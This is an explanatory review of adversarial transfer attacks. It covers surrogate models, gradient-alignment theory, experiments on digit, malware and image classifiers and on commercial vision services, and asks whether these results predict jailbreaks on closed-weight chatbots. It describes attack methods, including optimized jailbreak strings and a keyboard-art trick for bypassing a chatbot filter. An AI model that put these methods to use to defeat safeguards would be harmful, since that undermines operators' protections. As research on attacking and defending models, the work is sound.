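# Do findings on attack transfer between classical classifiers predict attacks on closed-weight frontier models?

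## Transfer attacks and closed-weight targets

In a transfer attack, an attacker crafts an input to fool one machine-learning model, the surrogate, and then gives it unchanged to another, the target. Transfer attacks matter most when the target is a closed-weight model, which outsiders can query but whose parameters, gradients and internal activations they cannot see. Most of the best-known commercial chatbots are closed-weight. Researchers first studied transfer between small classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of labels, and found regularities in when it succeeds. Whether those regularities hold for attacks on today's closed models is an empirical question.

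### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input, usually called an "adversarial example" in the literature, is one that an attacker has altered so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by .007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, but the photograph looks the same to a person. The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the figure.

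Text can't be changed in such tiny steps, because no word is a thousandth of a unit away from another. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that withholds information when a forbidden term appears in plain English but supplies it when the term is drawn with keyboard characters, though both requests mean the same thing. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

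### What the attacker can see

In the white-box setting the attacker has the target itself, parameters included. Researchers study this case mainly to learn how bad things could get.

In a query-based attack, the attacker sees only the target's outputs and adjusts the input after each reply. Some services return confidence scores, which the attacker can use to estimate gradients. Others return only a final label, so the attacker has to find the boundary between labels by trial and error. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

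In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts the attack entirely on a surrogate model. Under the strict definition in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker has full access to one or more surrogates, has no access to the target's parameters or gradients, and does not query the target while crafting the attack. Authors often call both transfer and query-based attacks "black-box", and the two can overlap, since some attackers train their surrogate on the target's answers.

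An attacker may choose a transfer attack even when the target model accepts queries. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) grant in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* that query-based attacks are more powerful, but point out that transfer attacks are cheaper and stealthier. Operators can also weaken query-based attacks by limiting how many queries a user may send (*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2025). However, a transfer attacker gets no feedback from the target and has to guess which defence the operator has chosen, whereas an attacker with access to weights or queries can react to it.

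### Input gradients and perturbation budgets

A model's loss is a number that measures how wrong its output is. Training changes the parameters to bring the loss down. An attacker with white-box access to a surrogate holds the parameters fixed and changes the input to push the loss up. The input gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the input changes, so it tells the attacker which way to move each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues' method takes a single step,

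$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),$$

where $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the parameters, $x$ the input, $y$ its correct label and $\eta$ the change to the input. Every pixel moves by the same amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

Such small changes can flip a label because their effects add up across many inputs. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even if $\epsilon$ stays small. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. Later methods repeat this step many times, moving the inputs back into the permitted region whenever they leave it.

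That permitted region is the perturbation budget, and it is usually measured in one of two ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or ordinary Euclidean distance. In a 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit, with values between 0 and 1, turning one pixel from black to white gives a value of 1 for both norms. Shifting every pixel by 8/255, a common allowance, gives an L-infinity norm of about 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 0.88. Both changes fit within an L2 budget of 1, but only the second fits within an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The same 8/255 shift on a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has an L2 norm of about 12, so L2 budgets for images of different sizes are not directly comparable.

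Jailbreaks usually have no perturbation budget, since a harmful reply counts as a failure whatever the input looked like. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position*, a critique of research on attacking language models, that researchers almost always set no bounds on the attacker's text.

Gradients are still useful for attacks on text, but less so. An attacker can use the gradients of a surrogate language model to search for a sequence of tokens (the word fragments such a model reads) that makes a compliant reply more likely. The result is an optimized jailbreak string. Because tokens are discrete, the gradient only roughly indicates which substitution will help, and Rando and colleagues describe the search as extremely inefficient and close to random.

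### Goals, surrogates and success rates

An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong output, such as any label other than "panda" for an image of a panda, while a targeted attack has to produce one chosen output. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier laboratory work held that untargeted attacks transfer easily and targeted ones almost never do. Jailbreaks fit neither category well. Many different replies would count as success, but they all fall within a narrow range that safety training steers the model away from, so jailbreaks are arguably closer to targeted attacks.

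Attackers now obtain surrogates differently. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, the main source of the classical theory, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) let the attacker train a surrogate. To distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s, they trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on a separate 5,900 from the same collection. The attacks worked about as well when the simpler surrogates were trained on only a fifth of that data. Few outsiders could train a comparable surrogate for a frontier language model, so they download an open-weight model, however closely it happens to resemble the target.

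Vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, may resemble each other in only one component, such as the vision encoder that turns an image into feature vectors. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) isolates the encoder by swapping it while keeping the rest of the system fixed, which researchers can't do with a closed-weight target.

An attacker unsure which surrogate to use can design a single input to fool an ensemble of several. Attackers commonly average the surrogates' outputs and attack the average, hoping that an input that fools all of them will also fool an unfamiliar model. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required.

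The attack success rate, the share of attempts judged successful under a stated criterion, is easy to misread. In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) consider a robust surrogate and a weak target. Fooling the surrogate takes a large perturbation, and a large, pervasive change would fool almost any weak model, so the success rate is high even if the direction found with the surrogate was poor. Maho et al. therefore compare attacks by the distortion each needs as well as by how often it works.

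For language models, the difficulty is judging whether an attack succeeded. Early studies searched the reply for set phrases, and later ones mostly use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues report that many implementations count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. Two studies that both report a 40% success rate may therefore have measured quite different things.

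### How a closed system differs from a laboratory classifier

The authors of the classical experiments had usually trained the target themselves. A closed frontier model departs from that arrangement in several ways:

- Outsiders know neither the architecture nor the training data. The attacker cannot draw surrogate data from the same source as the target's, as Demontis and colleagues' attacker did.
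- The output is open-ended. A classifier picks from a short list, so an error is plain. Commercial image services already blur this: when Mao and colleagues sent a picture of the digit zero to Amazon's Rekognition service, it returned "Text", "Number" and "Symbol", all with over 96% confidence. None of those is wrong, and none is "zero". With free text, deciding whether an attack worked becomes a matter of judgement.
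- The system may process the input before the model receives it. An image perturbation that depends on exact pixel values can lose its effect if the service resizes or recompresses the picture.
- Filters may surround the model and screen what goes in or comes out. A jailbreak can then work on the model and fail on the product, and the attacker sees only the failure.
- The developer may update the system without announcing it. A success rate measured in spring may describe something that users can no longer reach by summer.

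The classical findings are about a model alone, but a test on a commercial service measures the whole system, including any filters. If an attack from one surrogate succeeds against product A and fails against product B, the model behind B may be less vulnerable, or B may have a better filter. The success rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### The classical regularities

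Demontis and colleagues tested linear classifiers, support vector machines, random forests and small neural networks on handwritten digits and Android malware, among other data. Three findings from this classical literature are at issue:

1. Some surrogates transfer better than others, in particular simple, strongly regularized ones (regularization is a penalty during training that keeps the learned function smooth) and, in some studies, certain architecture families.
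2. The more closely the surrogate's input gradient lines up with the target's, the better attacks transfer; this is gradient alignment.
3. Targets of low complexity resist attack better, because their loss rises less steeply as the input changes.

Demontis and colleagues compare complexity only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, so the third finding does not support ranking a linear classifier against a neural network, let alone one company's chatbot against another's. They also state that an attacker cannot measure gradient alignment directly in the black-box case.

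### What counts as a prediction

"Predict" can mean at least three things here, and a finding might predict attacks in one sense but not the others. For example, a finding can fit the results of an attack after the fact even if it would not have helped anyone forecast them.

The most practical prediction is a ranking of candidate surrogates, made before the attack and then checked against the success rates. The choice of surrogate matters greatly. In a study of 48 image models, Maho and colleagues showed that, against one of them, an attacker who picks a surrogate at random has almost a 50% chance of doing worse than a query-based attack that uses no surrogate. Their selection method works but needs a few queries to the target, which makes it a weaker form of prediction than a rule based on public facts about the surrogates.

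A ranking of surrogates does not show which of several closed models will fail most often on a fixed set of crafted inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained to withstand adversarial inputs. Inputs crafted on the ordinary network produced a 19.6% error rate on the hardened one, while inputs crafted on the hardened network produced 40.9% on the ordinary one, so the hardened network was both the harder target and the better surrogate.

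Forecasting the success rate itself is the most demanding task. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) propose that an organization test its own model before release, using some surrogates with high representation similarity to it and some with low, and then estimate the risk by regression. Representation similarity is how far two models agree on which inputs lie close together in their internal activations. Cox and Bunzel report no experiments, so the method remains a proposal. It also assumes that the forecaster is the developer, who has the weights, while an outside attacker would have to make the forecast without them.

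Even an accurate forecast of how often attacks transfer doesn't show whether a particular input will. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, used one surrogate network to craft 100 adversarial versions of each of 1,000 digit images. They then trained 100 target networks that differed from the surrogate only in the random numbers training started from, and tried every input on each of them. How often an input transferred depended heavily on the original image and very little on which of its 100 versions was used. They nonetheless conclude that predicting whether a given input will fool a given target is practically impossible without access to the target's parameters. That would deter someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition, their example, because an 80% chance of success is not good enough. It matters less to someone sending jailbreaks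 to a chatbot, who can often try again and is therefore interested in the rate.

Explaining a transfer result afterwards is much easier than predicting it. A dozen surrogates will differ in size, age, architecture and training data, so once the success rates are known, some property will probably correlate with them. Gradient alignment accounts for transfer well in the laboratory, but computing it requires the target's own gradients. A researcher who owns both models can calculate it before or after the attack. An outsider facing a closed model can use it to predict transfer only if some measurable substitute works as well.

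## What the theory from small classifiers predicts

Attackers used surrogates before anyone had a theory of which ones work. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors that sort PDF files into legitimate and malicious by counting the keywords in them. They trained each surrogate on 100 files, a fifth as many as the detector was trained on, and labelled those files with the detector's classifications. They then added keywords to malicious files, choosing the ones that most lowered the surrogate's maliciousness score. The altered files got past the real detector almost as often as files crafted with full knowledge of it. Using the files' true labels instead of the detector's classifications gave similar results, so the attack did not depend on querying the detector.

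Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, compared different kinds of classifier on handwritten digits. They trained five copies of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 images. Inputs crafted to fool one logistic regression model (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) also fooled the other four more than 94% of the time. Between neural networks, this rate was as low as 49%. Inputs crafted on other kinds of model fooled a decision tree 47% to 89% of the time and a neural network 1% to 38% of the time, depending on the source model. They also trained a logistic regression surrogate on the answers to 800 queries and crafted inputs on it to attack classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96% and 89% of them.

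Attacks transfer at rates that depend heavily on the pair of models. Neither paper derives those rates from measurable properties of the two models, which Demontis and colleagues set out to do.

### Deriving the loss increase

Write $\ell(x)$ for the target's loss on an input $x$ with its correct label, and $\hat{\ell}(x)$ for the surrogate's loss on the same input. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ whose L2 norm may not exceed the budget $\epsilon$. Demontis and colleagues measure transfer by the loss that the target ends up with, and they begin by treating that loss as a straight slope around $x$:

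$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta^\top \nabla \ell(x).$$

The last term is the increase in loss. It is largest when $\delta$ points along the target's input gradient $\nabla\ell(x)$, but the attacker cannot see that gradient. The attacker can only solve the same problem on the surrogate, where the best choice is to spend the whole budget in the direction of the surrogate's gradient:

$$\hat{\delta} = \epsilon \, \frac{\nabla\hat{\ell}(x)}{\|\nabla\hat{\ell}(x)\|_2}.$$

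Putting this perturbation into the target's slope gives

$$\Delta\ell = \epsilon \, \frac{\nabla\hat{\ell}(x)^\top \nabla\ell(x)}{\|\nabla\hat{\ell}(x)\|_2}.$$

Multiplying and dividing by the length of the target's gradient separates this into three factors:

$$\Delta\ell = \epsilon \cdot R \cdot S, \qquad R = \frac{\nabla\hat{\ell}(x)^\top \nabla\ell(x)}{\|\nabla\hat{\ell}(x)\|_2\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_2}, \qquad S = \|\nabla\ell(x)\|_2.$$

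$R$ is gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. $S$ is the size of the input gradient and depends only on the target. An attacker with full access to the target would have $R = 1$ and raise the loss by $\epsilon S$, so $R$ is the fraction of this white-box increase that an attacker achieves using a surrogate. Demontis and colleagues describe $R$ this way in the slides for their conference talk. If $R$ is negative, the attack makes the target more accurate.

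The length of the surrogate's gradient no longer matters, so a surrogate whose loss rises steeply is no better than one whose loss rises gently if both rise in the same direction.

The formula changes a little for other budgets. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient, and $S$ becomes the sum of the absolute values in the target's gradient. The counterpart of $R$ is the share of that sum on pixels where the two gradients have the same sign, minus the share where the signs differ. If the signs match on pixels that carry 60% of the sum, the attack keeps 20% of the white-box increase. Under an L1 budget, which caps the total change summed over all pixels, the best attack concentrates on the few pixels with the largest gradients, so transfer depends on whether those pixels are the same for the surrogate and the target.

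### A worked example

Suppose the budget is 0.5, and consider two pairs of models.

| | Budget | $R$ | $S$ | Transferred increase | White-box increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-aligned surrogate, smooth target | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Poorly aligned surrogate, sharp target | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The poorly aligned surrogate does more damage. It keeps only a fifth of the white-box increase, but that increase is much larger on the sharp target. Alignment alone therefore cannot rank attacks across targets, but it can rank surrogates against a single target, because $S$ and the budget are then the same for every surrogate. Against the sharp target, a surrogate with $R = 0.6$ would add 1.2, while the one with $R = 0.2$ adds 0.4.

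Whether the label changes depends on the starting loss as well as the increase. In Demontis and colleagues' experiments, the attack loss is the classifier's score, signed so that a correctly classified input has a negative loss, and the label flips when the loss passes zero. If both targets in the example start at −0.35, the smooth one ends at −0.05 and still classifies the input correctly, while the sharp one ends at 0.05 and misclassifies it. If both started at −1, the same increases would not change either label.

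$R$ and $S$ also vary between inputs. Demontis and colleagues average each over many inputs before comparing models, but the average of a product need not equal the product of the averages. So although the formula is exact for a single image under the straight-slope assumption, it is only a guide to success rates across a thousand images.

Ranking surrogates for a fixed target also requires large enough differences in $R$. Input gradients can be nearly orthogonal between large networks, and if $R$ falls from 0.6 to 0.05, the predicted increase shrinks twelvefold.

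### Loss variability

The product contains nothing about how the surrogate came to have its particular gradient. Demontis and colleagues therefore define a separate quantity, loss variability:

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\hat{\ell}(x)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\hat{\ell}(x)\big]^2.$$

Here $D$ is a training set for the surrogate, and the averages run over fresh training sets from the same source. $V$ is the variance of the surrogate's loss at one input across retrained copies. If three copies have losses of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, $V$ is about 0.002. If they have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the average loss is still 0.5, but $V$ is about 0.087.

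High $V$ should hurt transfer because attacks usually take many small steps uphill on the surrogate's loss, and on a rugged surface they can stop at a local peak. If that peak exists only because of the surrogate's particular training sample, the target probably lacks it. The formula's straight-slope approximation leaves out this curvature, so $V$ is more a warning sign about the surrogate than a fourth factor in the formula.

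Measuring $V$ requires retraining the model several times. Demontis and colleagues used ten training sets, and retraining that many times takes little compute for a digit classifier but a lot for a large language model.

All three quantities are related to a model's complexity, meaning its capacity to fit its training data. The theory predicts that simpler, more strongly regularized models are harder to attack and make better surrogates. A strongly regularized target has a smaller $S$. A strongly regularized surrogate has a lower $V$ and a more stable gradient, which tends to align better with other models' gradients.

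### Handwritten digits

Demontis and colleagues ran their main test on the handwritten 8s and 9s, repeating it ten times with different splits of the data and 1,000 test images each time. They used six learning algorithms and built a complex and a simple version with each, chosen to have similar accuracy on unaltered images. Besides logistic regression, they used:

- support vector machines (SVMs), which place the boundary between classes as far as possible from the training examples, in a linear version and in a version with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel that allows curved boundaries;
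- ridge classifiers, linear models fitted by least squares with a penalty on large weights;
- neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons;
- random forests, in which 30 decision trees vote.

A random forest has no gradient to follow, so it could serve only as a target. That left ten surrogates and twelve targets.

The table gives error rates on the altered images. The target figures come from white-box attacks with an L2 budget of 1. The surrogate figures are averages over all twelve targets with a budget of 2.

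| Learning algorithm | Complex target | Simple target | Complex surrogate | Simple surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 96% | 19% | 22% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 60% | 31% | 51% |
| Ridge | 100% | 83% | 21% | 43% |
| RBF SVM | 17% | 10% | 57% | 68% |
| Neural network | 31% | 21% | 56% | 66% |

In every row, the simpler target made fewer errors and the simpler surrogate caused more errors. The simpler targets also had smaller gradients. According to the slides, the average gradient size for the RBF SVM fell from 0.16 to 0.08. Demontis and colleagues found each difference between the two versions statistically significant across the ten repetitions.

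The advantage of a simple surrogate is 47 percentage points for the linear SVM but only 10 for the neural network, the one learner here from the same broad family as a frontier model. With a budget of 5, the two neural network surrogates caused error rates of 95% and 94%, because almost any surrogate works with a budget that large.

The columns for targets also need care, because they describe attackers with full access. When the attack on the two linear SVMs is instead transferred from a surrogate, a simple linear SVM trained on other data, the complex target's error rate drops from 96% to 28% and the simple target's from 19% to 14%, again with a budget of 1. The complex target is still more vulnerable, but its error rate is now about twice the simple target's rather than five times. Gradient alignment accounts for this rather well. $R$ is 0.32 between the surrogate and the complex target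 and 0.88 between the surrogate and the simple one, so the attack loses more of its effect against the complex target. Complexity made that target's loss steeper but also made its gradient harder to guess. White-box results can therefore exaggerate how much protection a simple model offers against transferred attacks.

Knowing the target's learning algorithm and settings helps less than one might expect. Two complex linear SVMs with identical settings, trained on separate halves of the same data, had an average alignment of 0.14, compared with 0.88 for two simple ones.

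To test alignment more generally, Demontis and colleagues compared $R$ with two other measures over all pairs of differentiable models. The correlation between $R$ and the similarity of the finished perturbations was 0.99, but this is not very informative, since a perturbation made by following a gradient will resemble the gradient. The better test compares $R$ with the quantity it is supposed to predict, which is the target's error rate under the transferred attack divided by its error rate under a white-box attack. That correlation was 0.91. Dividing by the white-box error removes most of the effect of the target's own vulnerability, so this is evidence that $R$ predicts how much of an attack's effectiveness transfers, but not that $R$ by itself predicts the success rate.

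The results in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) also fit this pattern. Networks trained with a penalty on large input gradients resisted adversarial inputs made on all the other models tested, and adversarial inputs made on those networks fooled the other models.

### Android malware

Digits are dense images in which an attacker can alter every pixel a little. The second dataset, DREBIN, instead describes about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps by a long list of features that are either present or absent, such as permissions and suspicious web addresses. Demontis and colleagues kept the 5,000 most informative features and trained on 30,000 apps. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a piece of malware (an L1 budget) but could not remove any, since removal might break the program. An attack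 succeeded if the detector, set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate apps, classified the malware as legitimate.

The main findings held, though less strongly. With 30 added features, simple linear SVM surrogates got malware past the targets 62% of the time on average, and complex ones 43%. Simple neural networks succeeded 62% of the time and complex ones 58%, and with ten added features both succeeded 35% of the time. The correlation between $R$ and the share of the attack that survived transfer fell to 0.69. One likely reason is that a cosine compares whole gradients, whereas an attack that may change only a few features depends on the gradients' largest entries.

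Random forests were the easiest targets to attack by transfer on digits but the most resistant on DREBIN. On digits, with a budget of 1, every surrogate raised their error rate to between 43% and 54%, while no other target's exceeded 28%. On DREBIN, even with 30 added features, only 2% to 15% of the malware evaded detection, compared with 5% without any attack.

The explanation lies in the trees' decision rules, not in gradients. Demontis and colleagues found rules with very fine thresholds in the trees trained on digits. One tree called an image an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack defeated it by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack changes nearly every pixel, so it is likely to cross some such threshold in every tree. An attack that changes only a few features leaves many trees unaffected, and those trees outvote the rest. Limiting the depth of the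 trees made almost no difference on digits. How well a target resists an attack can thus depend on how its structure matches the form of the perturbation, which no measure of smoothness captures.

### Poisoning

Demontis and colleagues applied the same theory to poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the data a model learns from instead of the inputs it receives later. The advice to use simple surrogates failed here. Surrogates generally worked best when their complexity matched the target's, and for SVM surrogates, higher loss variability was associated with better transfer, not worse. When poisoned points made up 20% of the digit training data, complex linear SVM surrogates raised the targets' average error to 11% and simple ones raised it to 6%, compared with 3% to 5% without poisoning.

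The proposed explanation is that in poisoning attacks, the attacker's loss is fairly stable whichever surrogate is used, so low variability brings little benefit and alignment matters more. The preference for simple surrogates is therefore a result about one kind of attack. It follows from the formula only where simplicity also improves alignment, which needs to be checked in each new setting.

### Premises to test on closed models

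The derivation assumes that perturbations are small enough, or the target smooth enough, for a linear approximation to hold. If the target's gradient can change by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the approximation can be wrong by up to $\beta\epsilon^2/2$. For the sharp target in the worked example, $\beta = 4$ would allow an error of 0.5, more than the predicted increase of 0.4. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) gives a later bound, built on work by Yang and colleagues, that accounts for this error by adding a curvature term to the terms for gradient size and similarity. The gradient terms grow in proportion to the budget and the curvature term grows with its square, so the curvature term dominates at large budgets.

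This premise sometimes fails even in the laboratory. In some of the poisoning experiments, the transferred attack did more damage than the white-box one, which the formula rules out because a cosine cannot exceed 1. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a smoother surrogate sometimes leads the attack to a better maximum than the target's own, less smooth objective would, and they note that others have seen the same thing with altered inputs. In Biggio and colleagues' experiments, neural networks looked far more robust than SVMs because the networks' output was almost flat around many malicious files, so $S$ was small there and the attack had no slope to follow. The networks became easier to evade when the attack included a term that pulled the files towards known legitimate ones.

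Jailbreaks fit this premise even less well because they use discrete tokens and have unlimited budgets. Attacks on images given to closed multimodal models are closer to the original setting, and researchers still use gradient arguments to explain them. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) argues that its method should transfer better than a simpler one after a single gradient step. The proof assumes a limit on how fast the closed model's gradient can change and a particular relation between that gradient and the surrogates' gradients. Outsiders cannot check either assumption.

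A cosine also requires two vectors with the same coordinates, so the surrogate and target must share an input space. Demontis and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the target represents its inputs. This seems reasonable for images, since both models take pixels, although a service that resizes pictures changes the coordinates. Two language models with different tokenizers have no common coordinates, so $R$ is undefined until someone chooses a mapping between their input spaces.

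The theory covers only outputs with two classes, and extending it to more is left to future work. When a digit can only be an 8 or a 9, there is one way to be wrong, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. With a thousand labels, the direction that leads away from "panda" may be the same in two models even when the directions that lead to "gibbon" are completely different. Each goal then has its own loss, gradients and $R$, and good alignment for one goal doesn't guarantee good alignment for another. To apply the theory to a chatbot, a researcher would first have to decide which replies the loss should reward.

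Finally, the theory's comparisons of complexity are valid only within a single learning algorithm. In the digit experiment, the complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients, yet the complex ridge classifier was easier to fool. Comparisons across algorithms fail partly because $S$ depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every weight in a linear classifier doubles its scores and its gradient, and therefore $S$, but it changes no labels and makes the model no more vulnerable. The same restriction applies to $V$ but not to $R$, which has no scale and can be used to compare surrogates of different kinds. An outsider can't look up the regularization settings of closed models to judge which is simpler. Mao and colleagues faced a similar problem when they tested the preference for simple surrogates on commercial image services. They measured complexity by the depth of the surrogate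 network, which is not what Demontis and colleagues had varied.

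## Tests on deep image classifiers and commercial recognition services

The deepest surrogate in Demontis and colleagues' digit experiments was a neural network with two hidden layers that chose between two labels. Modern image classifiers have dozens of layers and often a thousand labels. Researchers who tested these classifiers as surrogates mostly compared them by architecture rather than by regularization.

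### VGG networks as surrogates

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested attacks between 18 networks from seven architecture families, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used each network to attack the other 17, for a total of 306 pairs. VGG-16 and VGG-19, two plain convolutional networks from 2014, were clearly the best surrogates in both targeted and untargeted attacks. Images crafted on most other networks fooled close relatives of the source network, such as a deeper version of the same design, but often failed against other designs.

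Su and colleagues tentatively suggest that adversarial examples made on VGG models transfer well because other designs grew out of VGG's simple stack of convolutions. They add that the model family whose examples transfer best may vary with the attack.

Transfer also depended on direction. Images crafted on VGG-16 often fooled Inception-v2, a network from another family, but images crafted on Inception-v2 fooled VGG-16 much less often. Gradient alignment can't explain this, because the cosine $R$ is the same in both directions, but the size of the target's gradient could. VGG-16 lies on Su and colleagues' frontier of accuracy against robustness, so Inception-v2, which is more accurate, must be easier to fool in a white-box attack. VGG-16 is therefore both the harder target and the better surrogate, as the classical theory predicts for a smoother model.

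Two details make the result harder to apply to a closed service. For the iterative attack, Su and colleagues mapped transfer at L-infinity budgets of 0.1 to 0.3, at least three times the usual 8/255. They also found that resizing an adversarial image could greatly reduce transfer, so they cropped or padded images to fit each target, but an attacker can't stop a commercial service from resizing images.

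### Slightly robust surrogates

Adversarial training adds adversarial images to the training data so that a network learns to classify them correctly. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested whether this makes the network a better surrogate. They used ResNet-50 networks trained at different strengths, where strength is the largest L2 perturbation used in training. On each network, they crafted 1,000 targeted images with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates for their most effective loss function.

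| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Strength 0.1 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The first two targets are convolutional networks, ViT is a transformer, and CLIP was trained to match images with captions. A little adversarial training of the surrogate made attacks on all four more successful. Against the convolutional targets, success peaked at a training strength near 0.1 and fell at higher strengths. Springer and colleagues suspect that a surrogate with heavy adversarial training doesn't use fragile image features that ordinary networks still use, so attacks on it don't change those features.

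The best strength of adversarial training for the surrogate depends on the target. Attacks on targets that had undergone strong adversarial training succeeded substantially more often as the surrogate's robustness increased. An outsider therefore can't tell which strength to use against a closed service.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, conjecture that the rise and fall comes from a trade-off between the surrogate's smoothness and how well its gradients align with those of ordinary targets. They measure smoothness by how fast the surrogate's input gradient changes as the input moves (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over images). As the training strength increased, smoothness improved steeply and then levelled off, while alignment kept falling. They suggest that the gain in smoothness outweighs the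 loss of alignment only at low strengths, and they test this explanation on surrogates trained in other ways.

Those tests show that a surrogate's smoothness alone poorly predicts how well its attacks transfer. Label smoothing, which trains a network to give less confident answers, made surrogates smoother but reduced their alignment. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it lowered the untargeted success rate against VGG-16 from 28.7% to 13.2%. Sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for parameters whose neighbours also give a low loss, produced less smooth surrogates than a direct penalty on input gradients. Its surrogates were still better in 23 of 24 comparisons on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, but worse in 21 of 24 on the ImageNet subset.

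Zhang and colleagues describe their findings as "partly conflicting" with Demontis and colleagues' preference for strongly regularized surrogates. The findings conflict with the practical advice but not with the theory, which already treated alignment and loss variability as separate quantities and did not imply that improving one would leave the other unharmed. The distinction between the two quantities matters to an attacker because only smoothness can be measured without the target.

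### Testing four closed services

Mao and colleagues tested attack transfer on Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu and Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud service). They used two tasks, recognizing objects from ten ImageNet classes and classifying faces as male or female. They tested Google only on object recognition because it did not offer gender classification.

Mao and colleagues ran what they call a stress test, combining nine attack algorithms with surrogates that differed in architecture, depth, training data and whether they had been pretrained on a larger collection. They applied each of the 180 resulting settings to the same 200 seed images, producing 36,000 adversarial images per task. The perturbation budget was 0.1, enough to leave mild visible noise.

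Scoring the object task took some work, since each service has its own vocabulary and returns several labels with confidence scores. For each of the ten classes, Mao and colleagues read the services' replies to unaltered images and listed by hand the labels that counted as correct. They ignored labels below a confidence of 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for Baidu and Aliyun, which tend to give lower scores. They then counted two outcomes:

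- An image is *misclassified* if no acceptable label for its true class remains above the threshold.
- An image is *matched* if the service returns a label for the wrong class that the surrogate chose.

An image counts as matched but not misclassified if the reply contains both the true label and the surrogate's wrong one. The lists included some broad labels, such as "sports" for a baseball, which makes misclassification look rarer and matching more common. But any images that the service would have got wrong without an attack raise the misclassification rate.

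Google misclassified an average of 23.2% of the altered object images across the ResNet surrogates, compared with 19.3% for Baidu, 7.1% for AWS and 6.4% for Aliyun. Matching rates ranged from 2.9% for Baidu to 10.0% for Google. In the gender task, average error rates ranged from 2.8% to 11.7%. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these numbers, because the thresholds and label lists differ.

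They used regression to estimate how much each factor contributed. The table shows how many percentage points of the variation in success rates each group of factors explained when added to the groups above it. It covers only ResNet surrogates, which account for 162 of the 180 settings.

| Factor | Objects misclassified | Objects matched | Women classified as men | Men classified as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
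| Service | 64.5 | 38.2 | 15.0 | 35.2 |
| Pretraining and training data | 1.1 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Attack algorithm | 24.3 | 15.7 | 34.0 | 13.6 |
| Surrogate depth | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The choice among these surrogates hardly affected the outcome, but they covered a narrow range, and a study with more varied surrogates could find larger differences.

### Targeted attacks and pretraining

Mao and colleagues compare their results with six conclusions from laboratory work. They report only partial agreement with the first, that targeted attacks almost never transfer, because the matching rate was above zero on every service. Their test of targeting is lenient, since the "target" is whatever wrong label the surrogate gave, out of only ten classes. Springer and colleagues assigned each image a wrong label in advance, from a thousand classes.

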